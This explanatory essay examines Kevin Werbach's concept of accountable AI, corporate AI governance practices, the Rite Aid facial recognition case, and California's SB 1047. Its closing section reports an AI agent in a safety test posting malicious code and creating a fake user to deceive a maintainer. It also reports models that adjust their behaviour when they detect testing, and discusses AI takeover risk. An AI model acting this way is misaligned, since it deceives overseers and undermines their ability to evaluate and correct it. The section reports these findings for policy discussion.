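# Kevin Werbach on accountable AI and how companies should govern it

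## What Werbach means by accountable AI

Accountable AI is Kevin Werbach's term for the practices organisations use to understand, manage and answer for the risks of their artificial intelligence. Werbach teaches law and business ethics as a professor at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania. He prefers the term to older ones such as AI ethics and responsible AI (the usual industry phrase for building and using AI according to stated ethical principles) because he thinks principles have no effect until somebody has to answer for them. The risks he means are mostly familiar, such as biased decisions, privacy violations, manipulation and error, but he also includes the use of AI in weapons development and terrorism.

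Werbach came to the subject from internet policy. After Harvard Law School he joined the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, where in the 1990s he was part of a small group that shaped American policy for the early internet, according to a July 2026 Wharton profile. He later founded a consulting and conference firm, came to Wharton in 2004, and wrote books on blockchain and on the use of game design in business. In 2016 he started a course on the ethical and strategic problems of data and AI. His podcast, The Road to Accountable AI, began in April 2024, and the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group he leads, began in January 2025. In a February 2025 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, he described a habit of taking up technologies while their effects are still uncertain, "before it was too late". He gives social media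 as an example of acting too late in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Is There Such A Thing As Accountable AI?*, an interview from early 2025, where he says that Facebook's influence was becoming evident for some time and "we didn't move fast enough".

### From responsibility to accountability

Werbach argues for the word "accountable" in *What is Accountable AI?*, an essay for *The Road to Accountable AI*, the newsletter that shares its name with the podcast. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it around the turn of 2024, since he mentions the US government's December 2023 action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and the essay came before his 5 February 2024 post on the six elements of accountable AI.

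The essay opens in a classroom. Werbach teaches a required MBA course called Responsibility in Business, and he begins it by asking the students to define "responsibility". Their answers go up on the screen as a word cloud. The exercise turns out to be harder than it looks, and somebody usually blurts out that responsibility means being responsible. Ethics and obedience to the law are both part of it, but Werbach thinks neither exhausts it. The word the class always comes round to, he writes, is accountability. (A year later he told the Philadelphia Citizen that it was the term *he* had typically landed on, which makes it sound a little less like the students' discovery.)

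Werbach's definition has three parts: you have obligations to others, your fulfilment of them "can be evaluated", and failing to meet them may have consequences. He calls this both a feeling and a reality, so a person has to feel the obligation as well as have it.

Werbach argues that responsibility without accountability goes wrong in one of two ways. It may amount to principles "which have no weight behind them". A lender, for example, might publish a commitment to fairness but never compare its approval rates across groups, and lose nothing if they were lopsided. Or responsibility may become compliance, which he finds too rigid for the problems companies meet. The same lender might run the one test a regulator prescribes and look no further. Accountability is supposed to sit between the two, binding companies while leaving room for argument about goals and for obligations that change.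 Werbach does not say where accountability ends and compliance begins. That boundary is hard to maintain because any evaluation needs a standard, and people can follow a written standard as mechanically as any other rule.

He also likes the word for its link to accounting, a discipline of measurement, standards and evaluation. "It's got counting in it", he told the Philadelphia Citizen, and so it turns attention from feelings to structures and management. AI did not yet have an established auditing profession when he began making this comparison. In *Why Accountable AI*, a follow-up post, he cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 84% of respondents expected independent audits of AI models to become mandatory within four years, while 18% believed they had the in-house expertise to audit their own systems.

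By the time of the essay, Werbach writes, hundreds of millions of people were already trying generative AI, and companies and governments were using AI to make decisions about billions. He thought the problems had been identified fairly well, so the main question for developers (who build AI systems) and deployers (who use them in their own business, often after buying them) had shifted from what they hoped to accomplish to how they would do it. He calls accountability the "bridge between why and how". It connects values such as fairness, and the demands of morality, policy and law, to the steps an organisation takes from day to day. He thinks other work is still needed too, by ethicists on the values, computer scientists on debiasing and interpretability, and advocates on legislation.

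### The rival names

The field Werbach is trying to rename has never had an agreed name. He traces it to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1970s and to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in the 1990s, and credits later researchers on algorithmic bias with giving it urgency. Its two leading academic conferences have lists of words as titles, one of which is Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Practitioners use "responsible AI" or "AI governance" for existing problems and "AI safety" for feared future ones. The European Union chose "trustworthy AI" when it began work on regulation in 2018. Werbach grants that all these phrases have value and expects none to replace the others completely.

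Werbach gave his objections most plainly in June 2024, in The Inquirer's *AI tools come with risks. This Wharton professor is teaching ‘accountable AI.’* He said AI ethics is one part of the subject, but focusing on it tempts people to dwell on principles at the expense of practical steps. Responsible AI is "closer", but it does not necessarily lead an organisation to build structures of accountability. He wants mechanisms that make particular people feel that "they are the ones who have the obligation". The following year he criticised the focus on ethics more sharply, arguing that nobody thinks you shouldn't be ethical, so agreeing to be ethical does not resolve the difficult questions.

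Werbach makes no comparable argument against trustworthy AI. His essay includes trustworthiness among the values that accountability covers, which makes it a goal that needs a method. He could also have pointed out that trustworthiness is usually a property of a system, whereas accountability, as he uses the term, belongs to people and organisations. A system may have excellent test results and still have nobody who must explain its failures.

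His later descriptions sound more like management. In February 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that accountable AI means systematically adopting practices that maximise AI's benefits and mitigate or redress its harms, with each risk connected to what somebody does about it. He no longer mentions the "others" to whom the original definition says obligations are owed. The emphasis suits a business audience. The announcement of *Accountable AI*, a Wharton webinar he led, presents the approach as a way to speed up effective use of AI rather than to slow development.

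### Law, norms and conscience

Werbach thinks people who call AI a "wild west" mistake a lack of accountability for a lack of law. Many existing laws already apply to AI, even in the United States, which has no general AI statute. He gave examples in Wharton Executive Education's *Accountable AI* (May 2024). HIPAA, the US health privacy law, at least partly governs whether a health-care company can train a language model on patient records. The Federal Trade Commission can use its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already pursued a company that hired English tutors for people in China. By Werbach's account, the company's hiring software excluded applicants over 55. The company blamed the algorithm but was still sanctioned.

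In the same article he says "We don't have regulations yet but a tidal wave is coming". Taken literally, the two positions conflict. He presumably means that general laws already applied to AI while rules written specifically for it were still coming, although his follow-up post lists the European Union, China and several US states as having already passed such rules. The article also promotes an executive course that he directs, and the prospect of new regulation gives readers a stronger reason to enrol than a patchwork of older laws does.

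Werbach sees legal sanctions as only one form of accountability. It can also come from the "little voice in your head", a friend or supervisor who gives guidance, or the rules and practices that govern your behaviour. He notes that many companies adopt internal processes and contract terms to guard against AI harms, even though no statute requires them to. He also wants legislation designed for AI, which he calls one piece of the solution.

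### Accountable to whom

Scholars who study accountability define it more narrowly, and their definition excludes the little voice. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, define it as a relation between an agent and a forum, the person or body that questions the agent, requires it to justify its conduct, and passes judgment. They set three conditions. Both sides must recognise the forum's authority, since otherwise the agent would report only by choice. The forum must be able to interrogate the agent. Its scrutiny must also limit what the agent can do with the power others have delegated to it. This outside scrutiny separates accountability from moral responsibility, and they write that "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." In their example, a bank uses AI to decide on loans, and a customer who suspects that a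 credit assessment relied on discriminatory data requests an explanation and possibly gets a revision.

Kun (2025) requires more in *Can AI be Accountable?*: the forum must be able to request information, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. His model is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the king of England. It provided for 25 elected barons, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force if he refused. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability", Kun writes, though he treats punishment as a tool for getting the AI changed. Novelli and colleagues are more lenient, holding that a regime with no means of enforcement is a surrogate for full accountability but still has some validity.

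Werbach's definition has the main elements of these accounts: obligations to others imply a relation, evaluation resembles judgment, and consequences resemble sanctions, although his "may" is weaker than Kun's requirement. But Werbach writes "can be evaluated" without saying by whom, and his definition gives nobody the right to demand an explanation. This allows conscience to count as accountability, although it fits poorly even with his own second condition because no one else can inspect it.

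Novelli and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's distinction between accountability as a virtue, a quality that people or institutions should have, and accountability as a mechanism, a procedure for holding them to account. Werbach's "feeling (and the reality)" covers both. The feeling has practical value for a manager, because an engineer with a conscience may raise a problem months before any regulator hears of it. But an outsider can judge whether a company is accountable only by examining the mechanism. Werbach's teaching has since moved closer to that view. The autumn 2026 description of his course, in Wharton's *Kevin Werbach*, has students work through who answers when AI systems break and "what evidence makes answering possible".

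The gap matters most when a company governs itself. A forum is easy enough to find inside the firm. Kun counts a manager who reviews AI developers' work as one, and Novelli and colleagues also list supervisors and shareholders. Knowledge at Wharton's *Operationalize AI Accountability*, a September 2025 playbook to which Werbach contributed, recommends a governance board with members from legal, risk, ethics and operations, and a named person or team responsible for each system. That gives the data scientists somebody to answer to, provided the authority is real. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes "nominal responsibility", in which a person is formally responsible but lacks the power to intervene. The playbook guards against this by asking that the responsible group have legal, ethical and operational authority.

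An internal board, however, does not make the company as a whole answer to anyone. If executives can overrule the board, the company is accountable only to itself, which does not count as accountability under the scholarly definition. For the company to be accountable, someone outside it must be able to question it.

Werbach has named different candidates for that role at different times. In May 2024 he said that boards and investors were asking about AI, and he retold the joke about two campers and a bear to argue that a company need not outrun the regulators, only the firms in the bottom quartile. In February 2025 he reported that many companies cared less about regulation than about failing in front of their customers. Speakers from industry said much the same at a conference he co-organised in February 2026. According to Wharton, Sarah Bird of Microsoft described clients' boards requesting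 two-hour briefings on responsible deployment before any project began. Such a client passes Kun's test because it can question its supplier and take its money elsewhere, but a job applicant rejected by the client's software has no such leverage. Kun thinks neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. He contrasts these products with Wi-Fi equipment, which nobody buys unless it works with other devices.

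By August 2026, Werbach was arguing against leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (2026). In October he said that government regulation may be necessary for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. This is a shift of emphasis, since he had wanted legislation from the start. Regulation would also provide an outside forum for holding companies accountable, which his definition leaves unspecified.

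Werbach concedes in the original essay that a company can easily call itself accountable "with no real commitment", just as it can call itself ethical or responsible, and many have. He replies that aspiring to accountability draws attention to constraints, trade-offs and assessments, which people can then turn into actions. He is partly right, because calling a company accountable raises the questions of to whom and by what measure, in a way that calling it ethical does not. But a company left to itself can choose who asks those questions and what they measure, and then calling itself accountable takes no more commitment than calling itself ethical or responsible.

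### Whether the tools exist

Werbach's own later statements undercut one premise of the essay. He wrote around the turn of 2024 that "technical and practical tools now exist to address most of" AI's problems, which was part of his reason for saying that the main question had become how. In February 2025 he told Knowledge at Wharton that everyone knew about the problems of privacy, bias, intellectual property and manipulation, "and yet we don't have good solutions". Around the same time he told the Philadelphia Citizen that people were talking far more about solutions than they had ten years earlier, but still did not know what all of them were. When the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative announced the new lab, he said that there was a long way to go and that the path was "now well-marked".

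The two statements differ partly in wording. A tool can address a problem without solving it. For example, a company can test a hiring system for bias and still have no agreed measure of fairness. The technology had also changed since the essay, and in the same February interview Werbach called explaining generative AI systems an area of advanced research. Even so, the later statement weakens the earlier argument. If good solutions are missing, a company may know what its obligations are, and to whom, and still be unable to meet them. Accountability would then require it to disclose and explain the failure, which is useful but less than Werbach promised in the essay.

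In February 2025, Werbach said that most companies were struggling and that even the advanced ones did not know which governance mechanisms were effective. He said the lab would therefore begin by finding out what organisations do and what succeeds, and would "certainly not" start by telling them the best practices. The September 2025 playbook nevertheless gave leaders six steps to follow. It included examples of what JP Morgan, Salesforce and Mastercard had set up, but no figures on how well any of it worked.

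## How a firm should govern its AI

Without figures showing that the six steps work, a company needs another reason to pay for them. Werbach's best reason is that AI failures drive customers away, which applies whatever the law requires. In February 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton about executives who already expected problems with some of their systems and worried how the market would react if a generative AI system gave customers false information. He gave The Philadelphia Citizen grimmer examples, including a companion app whose users become addicted and kill themselves. He said no company wants to admit afterwards that it did not foresee the harm or do what it could to limit it.

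The Wharton Accountable AI Lab has since written about real failures. In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had several severe outages in one week, and one of them blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours. An outage like that is expensive regardless of how AI is regulated. The Lab treats the episode as a lesson in governing AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. It also describes a retailer and a consulting firm that exposed data through their AI chat systems in February and March.

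Werbach argues that a company that can show its AI is under control should also be able to introduce it faster, because people hesitate to use systems they distrust. In *Why Accountable AI* he cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, while 10% were more excited than concerned. He also cites a survey of marketing leaders by the firm Algomarketing, in which three quarters said ethical concerns had already delayed projects. If a bank has built a chatbot but nobody there has the authority to decide whether its error rate is acceptable, the project waits. A review with a stated error limit and a named decision-maker would settle whether to launch it.

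This is plausible, but the surveys do not test the claim. They show distrust and delay, and governance can also cause delay. Werbach admits that a manager may have to accept "possible delays and restrictions". His Walmart example does not test the claim either. He told Pharmaceutical Executive that the retailer had adopted a responsible AI pledge and continuous monitoring, and that customer satisfaction scores had risen by about 38%. But the rise followed the introduction of a conversational AI platform, so it is evidence for the platform rather than the pledge.

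The evidence on losses is a little better. Werbach cites a 2022 DataRobot survey in which more than a third of respondents said their firm had had incidents of AI bias. Of those, 62% said their firm had lost revenue as a result, and 61% said it had lost customers. But DataRobot sells AI software, and the respondents judged for themselves what had caused the losses.

More companies now disclose AI as a risk. Around the turn of 2024, Werbach reported a count by the law firm Weil Gotshal that found 18% of S&P 500 companies had discussed AI as a risk factor in their 2023 annual filings. Wharton Executive Education's *The Business Case for Proactive AI Governance* (2025) gives later figures of 60% of large US companies in one study and more than half of the Fortune 500 in another, up from 9% in 2022. The groups differ, so only the Fortune 500 figures show a trend. Disclosing a risk does not require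 a company to do anything about it, and lawyers add such warnings partly to protect the company if shareholders later sue.

Werbach also cites regulation as a reason for governance, but that reason has become less dependable. In May 2024 he told Wharton Executive Education (2024) that he expected formal legal requirements "fairly soon". The March 2025 version of the article omits that remark and notes that the federal government had rescinded AI rules, although he repeated his prediction of a tidal wave. In 2026 European lawmakers agreed to delay several of the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. A company could reasonably postpone governance if its only aim was to meet those deadlines, but not if it feared losing customers.

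### Policies, owners and records

A company needs to know which AI systems it uses before it can govern them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *From Oversight to Advantage*, an article based on conversations with Werbach and others, recommends starting with an inventory of every system in use, including unofficial tools that employees have adopted. It then recommends building procedures around a published framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The article gives this advice in paraphrase, not as a quotation from Werbach.

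The September 2025 playbook from Knowledge at Wharton covers what to do with each system on the list. Its six steps are separate from the six concerns in Werbach's February 2024 post, *Elements of Accountable AI*. Under the playbook, leaders first write down what the system is for and what it must not do, such as facial recognition in sensitive contexts. The governance board then sets standards, reviews the highest-stakes uses and updates the limits as the technology changes. Each system has a named owner who is responsible for its effects as well as its technical performance, and who has a clear way to raise concerns while the system is running.

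The fourth step is explainability. The playbook tells companies to use models they can explain to non-experts, including why a model made a specific decision, and adds that "If a decision can't be explained, it can't be trusted." Read literally, this would rule out much of generative AI, since Werbach had said seven months earlier that explaining such systems was still a matter for advanced research. A company can explain what a chatbot is for, what data it receives and who checks its answers, but usually not why the model produced one sentence rather than another. The step makes more sense for a system that ranks loan applicants, where the company can choose a simpler model and applicants have good reason to ask about their ranking.

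The company then tests the system by regularly auditing its outputs for bias and harm, and by simulating unusual cases with real or synthetic data. The playbook ties these audits to "organizational values and risk tolerance", so the company sets its own standard for passing. Unlike some laws that mandate bias audits, the playbook does not require an outside auditor.

Finally, the company records how it trained, tested, deployed and updated the system, and shares a summary with employees and other stakeholders. Many models come without such records. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails*, Cornelia Walther cites an analysis of nearly 75,000 repositories on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analysis found that fewer than half included a model card, the standard document describing a model. Many of those repositories are presumably experiments that no business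 will use, but a company that builds on an undocumented model has to produce the missing documentation itself.

Werbach told Pharmaceutical Executive that accountable AI is a job for senior executives and boards as well as lawyers, and that legal departments "can't be just about saying 'No'". But Pippa Begg, who runs the board-advisory firm Board Intelligence, told the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative that 83% of boards in her firm's polling felt unprepared to harness AI effectively. Her firm sells services to boards, so it benefits from this finding. Begg's worry is almost the opposite of Werbach's, because she thinks boards fall back on discussing risk and end up paralysed.

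### Developers, deployers and small firms

Werbach says that duties should differ between a company doing "hardcore technical development" of models, a large enterprise that buys its AI and a small startup. He says they also depend on the industry. *Why Accountable AI* adds that one organisation may weigh the risks differently for different systems. Werbach does not give a separate list for each kind of company, but some of the differences follow from the steps.

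A developer can record how it trained a model, but a deployer that bought the model has to get this information from the seller, preferably before signing the contract. The deployer then has to test the system on its own customers, whom the developer has never seen. Large buyers can insist on getting the information. According to the playbook, JP Morgan's chief information security officer published a letter to the bank's suppliers in April 2025, and the bank has more than 20 staff for responsible AI, not counting several related functions.

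A small firm has neither the staff nor the bargaining power to do all this. Werbach predicted in March 2025 that every organisation would spend "millions, if not billions" of dollars on AI governance, which cannot be true of a ten-person startup. In a company that size, the founder who wants to launch the product may also be the governance board and the named owner. Writing down limits and keeping records would still be cheap and useful. But the firm cannot review itself independently, so questions from customers or an outside auditor matter more to it than to a bank.

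### What banks already do

Banks have worked this way for years with the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, a Wharton scholar of financial regulation, took up the comparison in a series called *Paradigms of AI Risk Management*. The Road to Accountable AI lists three instalments from early March 2025: an introduction, a history of AI risk management, and a survey of AI law as of November 2024. The series offers "lessons (and anti-lessons)" from bank supervision. The anti-lessons are presumably practices that AI regulators should avoid copying.

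The basic method, model risk management, comes from guidance that the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued in 2011. A bank keeps an inventory of its models that records each one's purpose and limits. People who neither built the model nor depend on it then validate it. They check that its theory and data suit its purpose, and they keep comparing its predictions with what happens. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the validators can restrict its use until the developers fix it. The validators need expertise and enough standing to prevail in disagreements with the business. The board oversees the process, and internal auditors check that people follow it.

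Werbach's advice to companies has counterparts to the inventory and the board, but nothing as strict as independent validation. Independent validation seems the most useful thing to borrow, because even a conscientious data scientist who has spent a year on a model is badly placed to decide against launching it.

The comparison has limits, some of them visible in the banks' own rules. US regulators updated the guidance on 17 April 2026. Open Banker explains that AI that produces quantitative estimates counts as a model and falls under it. The updated guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. A neural network that scores credit applications is therefore covered, while an agent that answers the same applicants' complaints is not. The gap reflects a practical difficulty, since a bank can later compare a default forecast with the outcome but usually can't do the same with a chatbot's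 answer.

Model risk management also exists mainly to keep banks sound. A model may protect the bank by predicting defaults accurately, yet treat some group of borrowers unfairly. Banks also have supervisors who can inspect their work, while most companies using AI do not. In *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese, 2025), the guest author, Penn law professor Cary Coglianese, raises a broader problem. He sees the variety of AI tools, uses and harms as the fundamental challenge for regulators. A method designed for one industry's forecasts may therefore not work well in other industries.

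### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Werbach mentions Rite Aid only in passing in *What is Accountable AI?*. The Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for five years and ordered it to destroy data. The case is a good test of the playbook because Rite Aid was a deployer that bought its technology from others, and most of its alleged failures were in management.

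According to the commission's December 2023 complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system compared shoppers' faces with a database of tens of thousands of images and alerted staff to a match. Staff might then follow the shopper, search them or call the police. The system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled.

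The commission alleged that, before turning the system on, Rite Aid had not considered how misidentification would affect shoppers. Writing down the system's purpose and limits should have exposed this omission, because the company would have had to decide what employees could do in response to an alert. The store loses some stock when the system misses a shoplifter, but a false match can lead employees to publicly accuse an innocent customer.

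Rite Aid's next chance to prevent the problem was when it bought the technology. It allegedly never asked its two suppliers how well they had tested it, and one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. A governance board with a lawyer on it should have caught that clause and insisted on testing the technology first. The company also filled its database with poor images, some of them from employees' phones, which made false matches more likely. A named person should have been responsible for the images and had the power to reject them.

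Testing for bias by comparing stores should have caught the most serious failure, which was that false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian communities than in mainly white ones. The complaint alleges that Rite Aid neither tested accuracy before launch nor tracked false matches afterwards. One person's image set off more than 900 alerts in less than five days, at over 130 stores around the country, more than one shopper would plausibly visit in that time. Anyone keeping the records that the playbook's last step requires would have seen that the system was broken.

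The steps for explaining the system and communicating about it also apply. Rite Aid allegedly gave staff too little training about false matches, did not tell customers about the technology, and discouraged employees from revealing it. This secrecy also exposes a weakness in the business case, which relies on customers' anger to discipline a company. Shoppers who don't know that a system exists cannot take their business elsewhere because of it, and Rite Aid's programme ran for about eight years even though the people it injured were customers.

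The steps might not have stopped Rite Aid at the time, even though each failure is easy to match to a step afterwards. A board worried about theft might have looked at the false matches and accepted them, and nothing in the playbook would have ruled that out, because it lets the company choose its own risk tolerance.

### How far practice has got

The people who run these programmes describe them as young. Werbach moderated a panel of three at the Lab's February 2026 conference, which Wharton reported on. Heather Domin of the IT services company HCLTech said that leading firms had moved from abstract principles to concrete policies, but that adoption across business was "very early". Sarah Bird of Microsoft said that practice was at an early stage even among the leaders. The panellists agreed that customer demand, as well as regulation, was driving investment. Domin said clients' requirements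 had stayed strong while US regulation shifted. This supports Werbach's business case, although the speakers' employers sell AI or related services and so have reason to stress how much their clients care.

Bird also described a problem that the playbook's steps handle badly. Microsoft had gone from a handful of teams releasing AI products to thousands a year, and now anyone in an organisation can build an agent in minutes. "My business program manager is making agents and throwing them out there," she said. Oliver Patel, who heads AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca, said as a guest on The Road to Accountable AI that the biggest hurdle ahead is governing AI that everyone in the workforce can use and build. An inventory quickly goes out of date if employees can make new systems this fast, and no board can review them all. A company would probably do better to control what data and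 tools any agent can reach, and to save the full review for agents that can do serious damage.

Survey figures fit the panel's account. Penn Almanac's *Wharton Launches Executive Online Education Program Strategies for Accountable AI*, from 2024, cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which 84% of executives thought responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, but 25% had comprehensive programmes. BCG sells advice on the subject and the announcement promoted a course, so both had an interest in showing a gap. Still, executives have little reason to understate their own programmes.

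None of these figures measures harm. The surveys and interviews that Werbach planned in early 2025 can establish what companies do. It is harder to find out whether these practices help, because a company that starts looking for failures will find more of them, and its incident count may rise even as its systems become safer. A fair study would have to count something the company does not control, such as complaints upheld by an outside body, and compare similar firms with and without a governance programme.

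Such governance can be criticized as box-ticking, because a company can appoint a board, name owners and fill in every form without changing any of its systems. Werbach's own pitch for governance comes close to inviting this objection. He advises companies to be able to tell a regulator, "Here's our program. It might not be perfect, or 100 percent effective", but a company that has produced only paperwork could say the same.

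In 2025 Werbach refused to tell companies what the best practices are, citing the diversity of AI. This partly addresses the problem of box-ticking, since a universal checklist would be the easiest thing to tick off. But *From Oversight to Advantage* advises companies to show "reasonable care", which it says courts and regulators are beginning to expect, and which includes using known best practices. If nobody yet knows which practices work, a company can only copy what others do, and a court may end up treating common practices as careful ones. The playbook doesn't settle this, because it mostly lists decisions a company should make without saying what a good decision would be.

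In banking, validators are supposed to be able to stop a model. Asking when a company's reviewers last stopped one is therefore a better test for an outsider than checking whether the documents exist. If the reviewers have never delayed, changed or cancelled a system, they probably have no power to do so, though the company may have been unusually lucky with its systems.

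## Catastrophic risk and the AI safety position

In a newsletter post of 19 August 2024, *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real*, Werbach divides AI regulation into AI safety and AI governance. AI safety concerns potentially catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI, while AI governance concerns the steps that everyone who builds or uses AI should take to map, measure and manage its risks. When a bank's reviewers stop a bad model, they mostly save the bank's own money, but some researchers fear that the most powerful AI could fail in ways that mostly harm people with no connection to the company responsible.

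Werbach thinks regulation is necessary both for mass harm from frontier models and for harms such as discriminatory bias. He gives the example of a drugstore that buys facial recognition to limit shoplifting, much as Rite Aid did. The drugstore need not worry that somebody will use its software to make a bioweapon, but it should take reasonable steps against discriminatory bias "or suffer consequences". Those steps would do nothing about mass harm from a frontier model. Werbach also noticed that AI companies and researchers had talked mostly about safety, while lawmakers had focused mostly on governance for five years. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI required only limited disclosures about the most powerful models.

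The division suits a drugstore better than a company that gives an AI agent broad access to its computers, because an agent built on a frontier model can make both ordinary mistakes and very dangerous ones. The bioweapon example also involves a person misusing AI, whereas by 2026 the most prominent warnings were about AI that nobody controls.

### The fear of losing control

Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, was later head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe,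 so his alarm is a change of mind.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, starts with the prospect that AI will soon do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. Better algorithms would then produce more and better automated researchers, which would find even better algorithms. If this loop overcomes diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything.

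His other premise is that AI agents, which developers reward for success at tasks, may learn that deceiving people or gaining power brings more reward. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this risk is not just theoretical. In his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, he described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. An explosion in AI research would leave less time to correct such behaviour and make its consequences worse. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expects people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

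Christiano's estimates of the risk have moved quickly. On 9 September he put it at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that in the November lectures he called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. The coin-flip estimate is conditional on nobody slowing down, so it isn't directly comparable with the September figures, but his one-year estimate seems to have more than doubled in ten weeks. Christiano says the September numbers are his subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They are good evidence that a well-placed expert is very worried, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

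Christiano does not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He told Patel that the industry's risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. He wants the world to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is close to Werbach's requirement that somebody be able to evaluate whether an obligation has been met. He says developers can do a lot alone, by improving safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk, but he thinks an acceptable level of risk also requires coordination within and between countries.

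Verification may also be difficult. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An auditor can assume that a lending model treats test applicants like real ones, but can't safely assume that a frontier model behaves the same way in tests as in everyday use. The auditor of a frontier model would probably need training records and logs of everyday use as well as test results.

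In November Christiano also called for developers to temporarily stop improving their training algorithms, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thought fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

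### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to passing a law about such risks in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered developers whose models cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then in use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that, unlike other state bills on AI, it dealt mainly with how companies develop models and less with misinformation, discrimination and similar problems in their output. Companies would have had to take precautions before training and before release against "critical harms", such as biological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

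According to Werbach, a developer would have had to follow safety standards and best practices, write a safety and security protocol, submit to audits, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control. The state attorney general could have acted against companies that failed to comply. The underlying duty was "reasonable care", the standard of ordinary negligence law, which requires the precautions a similar organisation would normally take rather than a guarantee of safety.

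Werbach at first believed critics who called the bill unnecessary, vague and a threat to American AI. He changed his mind after reading it and following its amendments. He still suspected that fears of catastrophe would prove overblown, but he thought reasonable prevention made sense given the great uncertainty and the large possible harm. Someone can therefore support a safety law for Werbach's reasons while rejecting Christiano's estimates.

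The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model, so work on the model alone can achieve only so much. Werbach found this objection compelling, but replied that model developers should still make an effort. He also thought it easier to oversee a few rich developers than the countless organisations and individuals who use their models. He was more worried about the AI Act's detailed demands on a broad range of developers and deployers.

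A reasonable care standard is weaker when companies are racing, because the normal level of care falls if they all take the same shortcuts. A court can still find a whole industry careless, but it needs some idea of what better practice would look like. Werbach says the amendments also removed penalties for an inadequate safety plan when no harm had occurred, which he counted as an improvement. This is an odd concession in a law about catastrophes, since a penalty imposed after a catastrophe can only help prevent it by deterring the company beforehand.

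### Whether the bill would have chilled AI development

Opponents predicted that SB 1047 would drive AI work out of California. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, collected their statements in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which quotes the AI Alliance as saying that the bill's "technically infeasible requirements" would chill innovation and could even hold back safety. Werbach answered such criticism on 26 August 2024 in *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*.

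He thought the large companies could afford to comply, because they were already spending billions and investing in alignment. They also saw AI as a race for the survival of their businesses, so he thought regulation would not make them give up, just as European penalties had not made social media companies abandon their business models. The $100 million threshold excluded startups. Someone who modified an open model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, would take on duties only after spending $10 million on the changes.

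Werbach took the worry about open models more seriously, because he thinks they spread power beyond a few companies and let more people work on safety. Developers of open models could not have met an early version of the shutdown requirement, since they do not control copies on other people's computers. The amended version covered only the developer's own copies. In response to the worry about losing ground to China, he pointed out that Chinese regulators already required extensive testing of language models before release.

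This defence works against the charge that the bill would have crippled the industry, but it also implies that the bill could have done only so much for safety. Werbach cites the race as a reason regulation would not slow the companies, while Christiano thinks the speed of the race is a large part of the danger. A law like SB 1047 might have made developers more careful, but it would not have given anyone much more time to solve alignment. Werbach wasn't asking for that in 2024, and he praised the bill as far more modest than proposals to license AI models.

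### SB 53 and the law now

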